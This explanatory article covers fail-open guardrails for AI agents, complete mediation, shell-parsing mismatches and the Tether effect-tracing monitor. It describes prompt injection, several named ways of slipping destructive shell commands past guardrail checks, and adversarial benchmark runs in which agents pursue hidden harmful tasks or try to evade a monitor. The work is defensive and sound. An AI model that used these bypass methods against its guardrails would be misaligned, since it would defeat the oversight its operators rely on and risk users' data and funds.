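# Fail-open defaults in AI agent guardrails and the principle of complete mediation

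## What a guardrail does and what a reference monitor requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model cannot act alone. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns probabilities for the next one, with no side effects and no notion of an action. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, reads its replies and runs its tools. A tool call is a request in the model's reply to run a named function with given arguments. If the harness runs the call, it may cause an effect, which is a change outside the model, such as a file written, a message sent or a payment made.

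Some of an agent's actions have effects that are expensive and hard to undo, so builders add guardrails, which are checks that can stop, change or hold an action. Many guardrails must first parse the action or sort it into a category, and this step sometimes fails because the text is malformed, a server does not reply or a classifier returns nothing. Some guardrails then let the action through, which computer security has long called failing open. The field's standard for judging access checks is the reference monitor, an access check that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough for people to verify. The closely related principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Researchers developed these ideas in the 1960s and 1970s for people sharing a large computer, and it is far from settled how well they apply to a language model with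 a set of tools.

### One refund in five steps

An online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The shop's policy lets the agent refund up to 200 dollars by itself, requires a member of staff for larger refunds, and limits every refund to what the customer paid. A customer writes that a 450-dollar camera arrived broken and asks for a refund.

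The model proposes a refund by producing text, usually in a structured format, that names the refund function and supplies an order number, an amount of 450 and a reason. No money has moved yet.

The harness parses that text into a function name and typed arguments. Parsing can fail because of a missing bracket, a function name that does not exist, or an amount written in words where the software expects a number.

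The decision point compares a proposed action with the policy and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask a person. It may be ten lines of code inside the harness, a policy server elsewhere on the network or a second language model. For this refund, the right verdict is to ask a person.

The enforcement point, which requested the verdict, now holds the refund until a staff member answers. It calls the payment service only if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it must tell the agent. *Kairos* (2026), the design of a monitor that holds an agent's effects at the system boundary, includes such a notice because an uninformed agent would continue as if the effect had taken place. In the shop, the agent would tell the customer to expect a refund that the staff had refused.

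Finally, the guardrail keeps a record. *Policy Engine*, from the documentation of the small open-source library ai-tool-guard, describes a typical record, which contains the verdict, the rules that matched, the time taken and the reason. A good record also separates the decision from the outcome, since the payment service can fail after the approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions with a formally verified checker, handles this by counting an admitted attempt against the agent's quota even when nobody knows whether the tool succeeded.

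The split between judging and enforcing is much older than AI agents. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policy and makes a decision, and a policy enforcement point, which requests decisions and enforces them. When these are separate components, the connection between them can fail. Even when one function does both jobs, the judging code can throw an error before it reaches a decision, and the enforcing code must still handle the request.

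### No rule, or no verdict

A verdict is missing when the check returns no usable answer because of a parse failure, an error, a timeout or an empty reply. A guardrail fails open if it then lets the action run, and fails closed if it refuses or holds the action. Suppose the shop's policy server is down, and the harness catches the error, logs it and calls the payment service anyway. The 450 dollars leave the account without anyone on the staff having seen the request. The policy itself was correct, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

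People often confuse failing closed with default deny, a policy that refuses whatever no rule permits. Failing closed applies when a check did not work, while default deny applies when a check worked but found no rule for the case. If the agent requests a store-credit function that the policy's author never thought of, default deny refuses it.

| | The action runs | The action does not run |
|---|---|---|
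| **No rule matches** (the check finished; the policy has no entry for the case) | Default allow | Default deny |
| **No verdict arrives** (the check broke down or its answer is unusable) | Fail open | Fail closed |

The choices in the two rows are independent. A team can keep a strict list of permitted functions and still fail open when the list doesn't load, so the list gives no protection while the fault lasts. A permissive policy can also run on an engine that blocks everything when it crashes. In ai-tool-guard, the verdict is "allow" when no rule matches, which is default allow. That setting doesn't determine what happens when the engine hits an error.

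XACML 3.0, an older access-control standard from OASIS, distinguishes the two rows of the table. Besides Permit and Deny, its decision point can return "Not Applicable" when no policy covers a request and "Indeterminate" when evaluation runs into an error. The standard leaves the basic enforcement point's behaviour undefined in both cases, but it also offers two variants. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses on anything other than Permit, and it refuses even a Permit if it cannot carry out an accompanying required action, such as notifying the finance team. A permit-biased one allows on anything other than Deny. Each variant therefore treats both cases the same way, which corresponds to a single column of the table. An engineer who wants to allow in one case and refuse in the other has to distinguish the two answers in code, which is impossible if the decision point returns only true or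 false.

A setting can also move a fault from one row of the table to the other unnoticed. In XACML 3.0, a policy can mark a piece of data as required, and the result is Indeterminate if that data is missing. By default, data is not required, and missing data yields an empty collection instead of an error. Suppose the shop's policy denies a refund when any amount in the request exceeds the limit. If a request arrives without an amount, the rule receives an empty collection and does not match, so the broken request looks like one the policy does not deny. Whether it goes through then depends on the top row, however carefully the engineers handled the bottom one.

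### The three requirements of 1972

The reference monitor entered general use through *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force that set out the conclusions of a panel led by E. L. Glaser of Case Western Reserve University. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Commercial systems could not offer this safely. Anderson wrote that their designers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls existed "to contain accidents or errors". The panel instead assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account, who would try to take over the machine by programming it.

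The panel proposed validating every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson called this idea the reference monitor, and called the hardware and software that implement it the reference validation mechanism. The mechanism must meet three requirements.

It must be tamperproof. Anderson regarded the reason as obvious: whoever can alter the check can make it approve anything.

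A reference monitor must always be invoked. If a designer suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Every exemption therefore enlarges what engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

It must also be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system. The panel did not accept trial attacks as a substitute. A "tiger team" that tries to break in can reveal flaws, but if the team gives up, the only honest conclusion is that the security of the system is unknown. (No known team had yet failed.)

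Anderson showed how the requirements work together on a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with the operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended the register's check, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the check would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already shown that it did not resist tampering.

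The same argument applies to agent harnesses. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that each agent's tools have their own access checks but no check covers the whole process. If the file tool refuses to write a file, the agent can still write it through the shell. The check inside the file tool is small, but the agent's other tools do not invoke it. If the whole harness counts as the check, the check covers more but is much harder to verify.

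Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor concept assumes that users are reliably identified, physical security and communications are in order, and the hardware works. The panel also thought a system was unlikely to be made secure by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security from the start. That judgement is relevant to agents because most guardrails were added to existing harnesses. Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems and found full equivalents for only 11 of 116 textbook mechanisms. Another 65 were missing, most of them protections. The researchers attribute the gap to agent builders treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system treats a running program as possibly hostile.

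### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Three years after the Air Force study, Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles drawn from experience. They offered the principles because no method existed for building a large system without flaws. The principles were warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review, but the violation may be harmless.

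The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965, seven years before the Air Force panel reported. The argument for it is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause refusals, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

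Suppose the shop's policy lists permitted refunds and its author forgets gift cards. The first customer with a faulty gift card is refused a refund and complains. If the policy instead lists forbidden refunds and its author misspells a function name, the rule never matches and the shop pays every refund of that kind. It may not discover the error until months later, in its accounts. Agents weaken this argument because a refusal goes first to the model, which may try something else without anyone reporting the fault. The guardrail's builders have to arrange for someone to see refusals if they want the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

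Read strictly, the principle concerns the top row of the table, where no rule matches, but its reasoning extends to the bottom row. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to a mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance. A handler that lets actions run after an error fails in the way they feared, by quietly allowing the action.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines complete mediation as the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and describes it as the main foundation of a protection system. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. It also requires scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

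That last point matters for agent guardrails because checking every action with a language model is slow. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents that intercepts a tool's system calls before they take effect. A language model judges the calls that no prepared profile covers. The guardrail stores each answer for the rest of the run, and it can extend an "allow" for one resource to everything under a parent resource. Reusing a decision for an identical request within one short run is a modest risk if the task and the user's authority stay the same. Extending an "allow" is harder to defend under the 1975 principle, because it approves access to resources without checking each one.

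Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace prevention. They found that computer systems rarely used this approach because discovery is hard to guarantee and a clever attacker can erase the traces. The fifth step of the refund is useful for investigation and repair, but it does not bring the money back.

### Two weakness classes

Both principles have a counterpart in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", covers designs in which an error makes the product fall back to a less secure state than other available options. According to the entry, designers usually do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps down administration and support costs. In one of its examples, a network switch whose address table overflows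 starts to act like a simple hub and sends everyone's traffic to every port, including an eavesdropper's. The 2025 OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application risks, includes this class of weakness under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

Vulnerability reports already include agent software that fails open. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent program OpenClaw that let a user install an untrusted plugin despite a failed security scan. The advisory rates the risk as low.

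MITRE's *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", covers products that do not check access each time someone uses a resource. In its first example, a web developer puts the check in the pages users visit but not in the library file behind them, which an attacker then requests directly. MITRE advises developers to identify all code paths that might reach a sensitive resource, route them through a single checking interface where possible, and avoid storing access decisions.

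One public vulnerability database has 129 records under failing open (GCVE, *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*) and only two under incomplete mediation (GCVE, *Not Using Complete Mediation*). The low second count doesn't show that incomplete mediation is rare. Both classes are abstract, and MITRE asks people filing reports to look for a more specific class first, so a missing check is often recorded under another class. MITRE also noted in its entry on failing open in 2008 that design flaws are hard to fix and that people rarely report them publicly.

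### Who writes the request

A bad tool call can result from a mistake by the model, such as writing 450 dollars when the customer paid 45, or from prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers the model against its user's wishes. It works because the system prompt, the user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the same model, which, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart. In the shop, the notes field of an order might contain hostile text. The agent opens the order for a legitimate reason, and the model then requests a refund that no customer asked for.

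*Agenra* assumes an attacker of this kind, who can place instructions in documents, messages or tool results and so influence which operations the agent requests, their arguments and their order. The stated goal is to block calls that violate the policy even if the agent proposes them deliberately. The guardrail therefore doesn't need to determine why the agent requested a call, since a forbidden 450-dollar refund is forbidden whether it results from a mistake or an attack.

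An attacker can also cause a refund that is within policy. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives a way to define that case by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that only follows a fixed plan. Both run under the same monitor with the same trusted inputs, while the attacker controls the untrusted content. The agent is insecure if the monitor allows an injected call that the reference agent could not have made. If the plan refunds only the order in the customer's request, a 150-dollar refund on a different order would be such a call, even though it is below the shop's limit. The definition needs a plan, which an open-ended request such as "sort out my complaints" hardly provides.

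Some builders address the threat with rules in the prompt, such as never refunding more than 200 dollars without approval. Li and colleagues judge that such rules satisfy none of Anderson's three requirements. The rule and the hostile text enter the same model, and nothing outside the model enforces the rule. A guardrail in code does better but may still fall short of the requirements. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor that checks every tool call without using a language model to decide, and evaluates it against them. By the paper's own account, the monitor is only partly tamperproof, and it is small enough to verify because it relies on matching text patterns, which an adversary can evade. *Kairos* points out that any monitor placed where the harness dispatches tools can observe only the actions that the agent declares.

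In both cases, error and injection, the model being checked writes the text that the check must read. The Honeywell's register compared a memory address with two bounds, and a hostile program could not change the result through persuasive wording. An agent's refund request, however, includes a reason in fluent prose along with an amount and an order number. The shop's decision point can partly protect itself by ignoring the reason and fetching the price from the order system, but it still relies on that system and on the order number that the model supplied. *Agenra* similarly acknowledges that if a directory the policy trusts has been compromised, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address. The shell commands that coding agents send are harder to check than a refund, which has only a few fields, because the argument is itself a small program.

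## Reading the action: command text, parsed commands and observed effects

A guardrail can evaluate only its own interpretation of an action. When a coding agent sends a shell command, the guardrail checks the text, and the shell parses it separately. If the two follow different rules, the guardrail can approve one action while the shell performs another. Failing closed doesn't prevent this, because it blocks actions only when the check fails to return a verdict, and here the check works normally and returns one.

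### What the shell does with a line of text

A shell is a program that starts other programs, and many agents use one called bash. Before bash runs a command, it splits the text into words, replaces variables with their values, runs nested commands and inserts their output, expands wildcards into lists of file names, and strips quotation marks. The program it starts receives only the result.

Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to count the lines in every spreadsheet in a folder. The command contains an asterisk, which bash expands into forty file names before it runs the counting program. One of those files may be the customer list. To detect that, a check on the command text would have to expand the asterisk exactly as bash will, in the same folder and at the same moment.

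MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists such mismatches as "Interpretation Conflict" (CWE-436). VulnCheck's advisory *roo code auto approve bypass via shell parser word boundary mismatch* assigns this class to a flaw in the coding agent Roo Code. The agent's check and bash had different rules for where a comment begins, so the check skipped text that bash then executed.

### Matching strings

The simplest check compares the raw command text with a list of patterns, such as the names of commands that delete files. It runs almost instantly, and anyone on the team can read the list. It also catches many mistakes that involve no attacker, since a model that deletes the wrong folder by accident will usually use an ordinary delete command.

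An agent can get past a list of forbidden commands by wording a command differently or by using another program with the same effect. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected more than 1,700 such lists from GitHub projects and found that 69.0 to 98.6% of them, depending on the file operation, failed to block the operation completely. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

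The mismatches between text and shell fall into a few classes. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey of open-source agents published in June 2026 by a company that sells AI security services, names five:

- Bash removes quotation marks, so a word in the text can differ from the word bash ends up with.
- Bash can produce the spaces between words by expanding a variable, so one word in the text can become several.
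- A nested command can compute the name of the program to run, and the name then never appears in the text.
- A chain of harmless-looking programs can decode hidden text and hand it to an interpreter.
- Many ordinary utilities have options that destroy or overwrite files, and few lists cover them.

The first four depend on how bash rewrites text. The last would remain even if the check read every word correctly, because catching it requires knowing what each program does with each option.

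Adversa AI found the problem in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, and then examined ten other popular agents. For each agent that had a check, the researchers extracted the matching code from the repository and tested it on 13 to 23 commands, depending on which classes applied. They then ran the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions in project files and tool results, and checked whether a marker file survived. They found ten of the eleven agents exploitable.

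That figure combines several faults. Five of the ten agents had a check that misread commands. Hermes, opencode and Goose compared patterns with raw text and let nearly everything through, including 16 of 16 test commands for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose. Cline and Roo Code read commands more carefully and let fewer through. Three other agents had no automatic check and relied on a person to approve each command, with a setting that turns off approval. The last two ran commands in a disposable container, with a documented setting that removes the container. These last five agents are dangerous once somebody changes the setting, but they provide little evidence of how well a check can read a command.

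Adversa AI acknowledges that the attacks also had two preconditions. First, the model had to issue the command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked directly but complied when the same command appeared as a routine project task. Second, the command had to reach the shell without a person approving it, which is usual in automated build systems but much less common on a developer's own machine.

A check that uses a list of patterns is small enough to verify, but people can verify only that it matches those patterns, not that it prevents deletions. Preventing deletions depends on bash and on every program installed on the machine, which the check does not include.

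### Tokens and grammar

A better check first splits the command into tokens, the words and operators that the shell will process. Splitting removes quotation marks, which blocks the first of Adversa AI's classes, and lets the check test each part of a chained command separately. This is only slightly harder to implement than string matching because libraries for splitting shell text already exist.

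In the survey, Roo Code's token-based check let through 4 of 18 test commands. Cline's let through 2 of 13 when the user had listed both permitted and forbidden commands, and 8 of 13 when the user had listed only forbidden ones. Both runs used the same code, so the difference comes from the policy and supports default deny. Even the stricter setting missed destructive options of permitted programs and commands nested inside a quoted argument, which the splitter keeps as a single token. In the live attacks on both agents, the user had permitted a common file-search program that can also delete what it finds.

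Parsing the full shell grammar goes further, producing a tree that shows which commands a line contains and how they nest, so a check can visit each one. The check also has to account for the rewriting that bash does after parsing. Opencode builds a tree but then compares its patterns with the raw text of each branch, which is why it failed all 16 tests.

Continue, the only agent that Adversa AI found robust, asks the user whenever it cannot tell what a command will do. It splits the command into tokens and asks if it finds a variable, whatever the command is. It checks nested commands the same way, and never treats the whole line more permissively than any command nested in it. It also asks when a chain of programs ends in an interpreter, without trying to work out what the interpreter would receive. Finally, it refuses a list of the most destructive commands regardless of the user's settings.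 In testing, it ran none of 21 commands without asking the user.

Adversa AI lists two remaining gaps in Continue's check: nested commands inside quoted arguments, and the many utilities with dangerous options. Given these gaps, Adversa AI is too generous in calling the design "sound". The check also depends on a person to respond when its verdict is "ask". Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that discards those verdicts. In that mode, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, and the list of outright refusals stopped the other six.

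Continue interrupts users with questions about everyday commands, including the many that contain a variable for the user's home folder and the nested command needed to create a folder named after today's date. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild the design in two days, so the interruptions are a bigger drawback than the engineering work. It attributes the automatic mode to these interruptions.

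Checks that parse commands can also fail when the parser reads a command differently from the shell. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* describes another flaw in Roo Code, whose parser replaced certain variable expressions with placeholders before it searched for nested commands, so it missed the commands inside those expressions. Closed-source products have had the same problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in parsing shell commands made it possible to bypass the check for read-only commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An attacker needed a way to add text to the model's context, and Anthropic had already released a fix. Each such fix removes one difference between the parser and bash but doesn't show how many remain.

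### Five advisories in October 2026

Five security advisories for coding agents and a library for building agents appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, says they share one pattern, in which the agent checks something other than what finally runs, and this description closely fits two of them.

Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, used a grammar parser to read commands. An attacker could store a nested command in a variable as plain text and have bash evaluate it later, so the parser found only the permitted command at the end of the line. Mistral released the fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory.

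Roo Code removed redirections, the parts of a command that send output to a file, before comparing the rest with its list of permitted commands. Its pattern for recognising redirections also matched text that bash reads differently, so bash ran a different command from the one the check approved. The developers had archived the project in May, so users who still have it installed will get no fix for this or the two flaws described above.

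The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, had a related flaw that did not involve a shell. Its Python version passed a session identifier unchecked to a command-line program, which could parse the identifier as one of its own options and run a program chosen by the attacker. This bypassed the library's permission settings. The flaw exposed only applications that accept session identifiers from outsiders, but the advisory rates it as critical.

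The other two cases involved no approval step. Junie CLI from JetBrains and ZCode from the Chinese company Z.ai could start tool servers named in a project's configuration file, and a stranger's project can name any server. ZCode started them as soon as the user opened the project. A better parser would not have helped, because neither product had a check at that point, so both cases are failures of complete mediation.

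### What the text cannot settle

Even a parser that read every command exactly as bash does could not always determine what a command will do, because a command can start a script, and a script can be any program. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

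A static check, which examines a program without running it, cannot always tell whether a script will delete the shop's order database. A script can perform any calculation that touches no files and then delete the database. Such a script deletes the database if and only if the calculation ends. A check that could always predict the deletion could therefore tell, for every calculation, whether it ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

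Real commands run on machines with limited memory, often under a time limit, so in principle someone could determine what a command will do by trying every case. In practice there are too many cases to try. The more immediate obstacle is that a script's behavior may depend on a web page it has yet to download or a file that another program is about to change, and analyzing the script's text can't reveal what either will contain.

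The theorem rules out a check that always answers yes or no and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes answers "unknown". A conservative approximation treats every effect it cannot rule out as if it will happen, and allows a command only if none of those effects breaks the policy. If the approximation covers every possible effect, no forbidden command gets through, but the check will also block some harmless ones. Continue's questions about variables are an approximation of this kind, with the two gaps already mentioned.

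A builder who wants more certainty than command text provides can either take the general-purpose language away from the agent or run the command in a sandbox and observe its effects.

### Tools with fixed arguments

The shop's refund function is an example of the first option. It is a typed tool, with a fixed list of arguments and a fixed type of value for each. The check and the payment service both use the amount 450 without having to interpret a sentence to find it. Rice's theorem is no obstacle here because the agent only supplies the arguments to a program that someone else wrote in advance.

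A policy is simpler to write when the agent acts through typed tools instead of a general shell tool. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, compares the two using rules written in Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services that can refer to earlier events. The rules were meant to stop an agent from uploading a file into which it had copied a secret inventory. If the agent copies files through a typed tool, each event in the record includes a source and a destination, and the rule is short. If it uses a general shell tool, the record contains only command strings, so the rule has to quote the copying command word for word, and the same copy written differently evades it.

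Even with typed tools, the short rule catches only one copy. Catching an agent that copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report takes a second rule. With *m* kinds of copying action, there are *m* to the power *j* possible chains of *j* copies. Covering chains of up to four copies with three kinds of action takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and these would still miss a chain of five. A blanket rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block the upload of a file copied from a public template.

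The main drawback is that the agent can do only what somebody has built a tool for. A refund agent may need six tools, but a coding agent has to build, test and repair software that its makers have never seen, and its users value it largely because it can run any command. Some builders then add a tool that takes a script as its only argument. That argument has a type and a name, but the tool still gives the agent a shell. As the session identifier in the Claude Agent SDK shows, even a simple argument stays simple only if every program that receives it treats it as a value.

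Amazon's Strands Box, which Sistla and colleagues also examined, has its own shell that records the files each built-in command reads and writes. Other permitted programs run in a separate sandbox without those records, so the rules have to match their command strings instead.

### Running the command to observe its effects

*Tether* describes a system that runs the agent's command in an isolated environment, records what the command does, and only then decides whether to apply the changes outside it.

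The isolation uses a copy-on-write layer. A program inside it can read the machine's actual files, but its changes go into a temporary layer and leave the originals untouched. Network requests cannot be undone once sent, so a local proxy holds each one while Tether checks everything the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it. If a command sends a permitted request and later attempts a forbidden change to a file, Tether can discard the change but cannot recall the request.

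While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Quotation marks and nested commands no longer matter, because bash has already interpreted them. But one command can make thousands of system calls, and a policy about individual calls would be unreadable, so Tether translates them into eleven abstract actions such as read, write, copy, delete and upload.

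Tether bases the translation on how data moves between files and processes. For each process, it keeps a list of the files the process has read, and it passes the list on to processes further down a chain. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a write if the list is empty, a copy if it holds one file and a concatenation if it holds several. If a process that has read local files sends something over the network, Tether records an upload of each of those files. If the process prints its output, Tether records that the agent has read the files, since the text goes to the model.

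This is also a conservative approximation. If a script reads one file and later writes something unrelated to another, Tether treats the first file as having been copied into the second. Sistla and colleagues accept the resulting false alarms because system calls do not show which bytes influenced which, and determining that exactly is undecidable in general.

Tether's policy then works with labels. Every file and network address has one, and in the simplest case the labels are Public and Sensitive. The agent's context, meaning whatever text the model has been given, also has a label. The main rules for updating them are:

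- **Copy:** the destination takes the label of the source.
- **Read:** the context takes the more sensitive of its own label and the file's.
- **Write:** the file takes the more sensitive of its own label and the context's.

The copy rule also depends on any label on the destination's folder. Copying does not change the context, because the data goes from file to file without passing through the model. If every copy also marked the context as sensitive, the agent would soon be unable to send anything.

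### One upload, allowed and then refused

In the paper's example, an agent has access to a company's server inventory, labeled Sensitive, and a status report, labeled Public. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The policy allows an upload only if the file is labeled Public. The agent issues three commands, and the first and third are identical.

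| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload, report to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy, inventory to report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Upload, report to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

A check that looks only at the current command cannot get this right, however well it parses. The first and third commands have the same text, syntax tree and effect on the network, so such a check must allow both or refuse both. The difference is the copy made between them, which Tether records as a changed label on the report.

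The copy is allowed because no rule covers it and the example's policy is default allow. It does no harm by itself. If the agent makes the copy in two steps through a temporary file, the label carries over at each step and the second upload still fails, so one rule replaces Dogwood's 120 patterns. The agent can still upload other public files.

### Results and scope

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the benign runs the agent only did its assigned task, and in the adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful one. The researchers rebuilt each environment inside Tether and replayed the commands. They used the same rules everywhere but set each task's labels and permitted hosts based on its description.

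Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs that were in scope, 199 from the first benchmark and 145 from the second. It also blocked 5 of 218 benign runs (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to check actions, stopped 91.6% of the same attacks in its default configuration and missed those that were hidden inside scripts and not visible in the command line.

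Most of the 74 false alarms are arguable. In 50 of them the agent edited a protected system file that its task had not mentioned, and in seven it contacted a host that the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, and a company that prohibits such actions would presumably agree. The other 17 come from the approximation. When an agent searches a whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secret ones and blocks what it does next.

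Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how often attacks occur. If there is one attack for every 1,000 honest runs, then at the overall rate of 4.7%, Tether interrupts 47 honest runs for each attack it stops.

The perfect score also needs some caution, because the researchers developed the policy by using a language model in a loop, testing each version on benchmark runs and improving the rules that did badly. The results show that a good policy exists for these runs, but a policy written for an unfamiliar environment may do worse. A separate test of the tracing was encouraging. An agent explicitly instructed to get around Tether initially succeeded in 40% of attempts, but it never succeeded after the researchers fixed the gaps this exposed, such as overlooked links between files. By Anderson's standard, an attacker giving up does not prove that a system is secure, but the test was still useful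 because each success revealed a specific fault that could be repaired.

A run is in scope only if Tether can trace every action in it. This excludes runs with programs that continue in the background after the command ends, or with operations inside a database. For these, Tether can only block the agent from starting background programs or connecting to databases at all. Sistla and colleagues calculate that this blunter policy would intercept another 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. It would also stop much of the honest work on a web service that keeps its data in a database.

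Other attacks have the same visible effects as normal work. If an agent may edit a source file, writing a line that introduces a security hole produces the same system calls as writing one that removes it. According to the paper, 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second require someone or something to understand the content, and no formal monitor can deal with them. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale when a refund is within the limit but the customer's story is untrue.

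Tether also depends on a lot of trusted software. It proves properties of the policy in a proof checker, but its trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the tracer, the copy-on-write layer, the proxy and the code that turns system calls into abstract actions. That is far more to trust than a list of patterns, and some of it is far too large to analyse completely. In exchange, the trusted software is much closer to the effects people care about.

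Running every command under a tracer is slow, and the tracing can time out before the check reaches a decision. In their experiments, Sistla and colleagues scored a run as fail-open if the tracing timed out, so an attack that ran past the time limit would have counted as a miss. Only one adversarial run timed out, and Tether had already blocked it.

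## Deciding what happens when no verdict arrives

When a tracer times out or a policy server is down, the harness receives no verdict but must still handle the tool call. Sometimes a developer has chosen how it does so, but often the behaviour comes from an error handler or default value that somebody wrote to keep the program from crashing.

### Five causes

The check may be unable to parse a call that the tool can still run, since the two often receive separate copies. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users attach hooks, which are programs that run at set points such as just before a shell command. On Windows, Cursor sent the hook a description of each command in JSON, a common format for structured data, with an invisible marker character in front. The commands themselves were fine, but the marker broke standard JSON parsing, so security hooks fell back to allowing commands,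 according to a reply in the forum thread *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*.

The check may also throw an error, for example because a policy file is missing. Some decision points return an error on purpose. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a governance layer that checks agents' tool calls. Oathpost's decision point evaluates every request with two independent policy engines and returns an error if they disagree.

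When a check times out, the decision point may be working correctly and may even have denied the call, but the harness has stopped waiting for the verdict. Long and complicated calls usually take longer to check, so they are more likely to time out.

A reply can arrive and still be unusable. The Cursor forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook* reports that Cursor ran a command when a hook's denial was not valid JSON, for instance because it contained an unescaped special character. Another thread, *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, describes hooks that printed a correct denial but finished so fast that, when the agent made many shell calls at once, Cursor sometimes captured only part of the text or none of it. Some of the denied commands ran as a result.

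Finally, the check may never start, because its path is wrong or a program it depends on is missing. This is easy to overlook, since a check that never ran cannot write to its own log.

### How a failure becomes an approval

The following pseudocode lets the action run in all five cases:

```
function check(call):
    verdict = ALLOW
    try:
        action = parse(call)
        reply  = ask_policy(action, timeout = 5 seconds)
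        if reply starts with "deny":
            verdict = DENY
    on any error:
        write_log("check failed")
    return verdict

if guardrail_loaded and check(call) == DENY:
    refuse(call)
else:
    run(call)
```

If the call does not parse, the policy server crashes or the five seconds run out, the program jumps to the error handler. The handler writes a line to the log, and the function returns the initial value of `verdict`, which is ALLOW. An empty or garbled reply causes no error, but it doesn't start with "deny", so the verdict stays ALLOW. If the guardrail did not load, the condition at the bottom is false and the program goes straight to `run`.

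None of these lines looks alarming in a code review. Programmers routinely give a variable a starting value, and a handler that logs an error and carries on is often good practice. The fault is that the code looks for a reason to refuse and runs the call if it finds none. The repair is to look for a reason to run it:

```
function check(call):
    try:
        action = parse(call)
        reply  = ask_policy(action, timeout = 5 seconds)
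        if reply is exactly ALLOW, DENY or ASK:
            return reply
        return NO_VERDICT
    on any error:
        return NO_VERDICT

verdict = check(call)
if verdict == ALLOW:     run(call)
else if verdict == ASK:  hold(call) and ask a person
else:                    refuse(call) and record why
```

Now only an explicit ALLOW leads to `run`. If the guardrail did not load, the program fails at the call to `check` and never reaches the tool. The separate value NO_VERDICT, like "Indeterminate" in the XACML standard, lets the enforcement point retry or alert an engineer when the check is broken, which it should not do after an ordinary denial.

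### A study of 496 model calls

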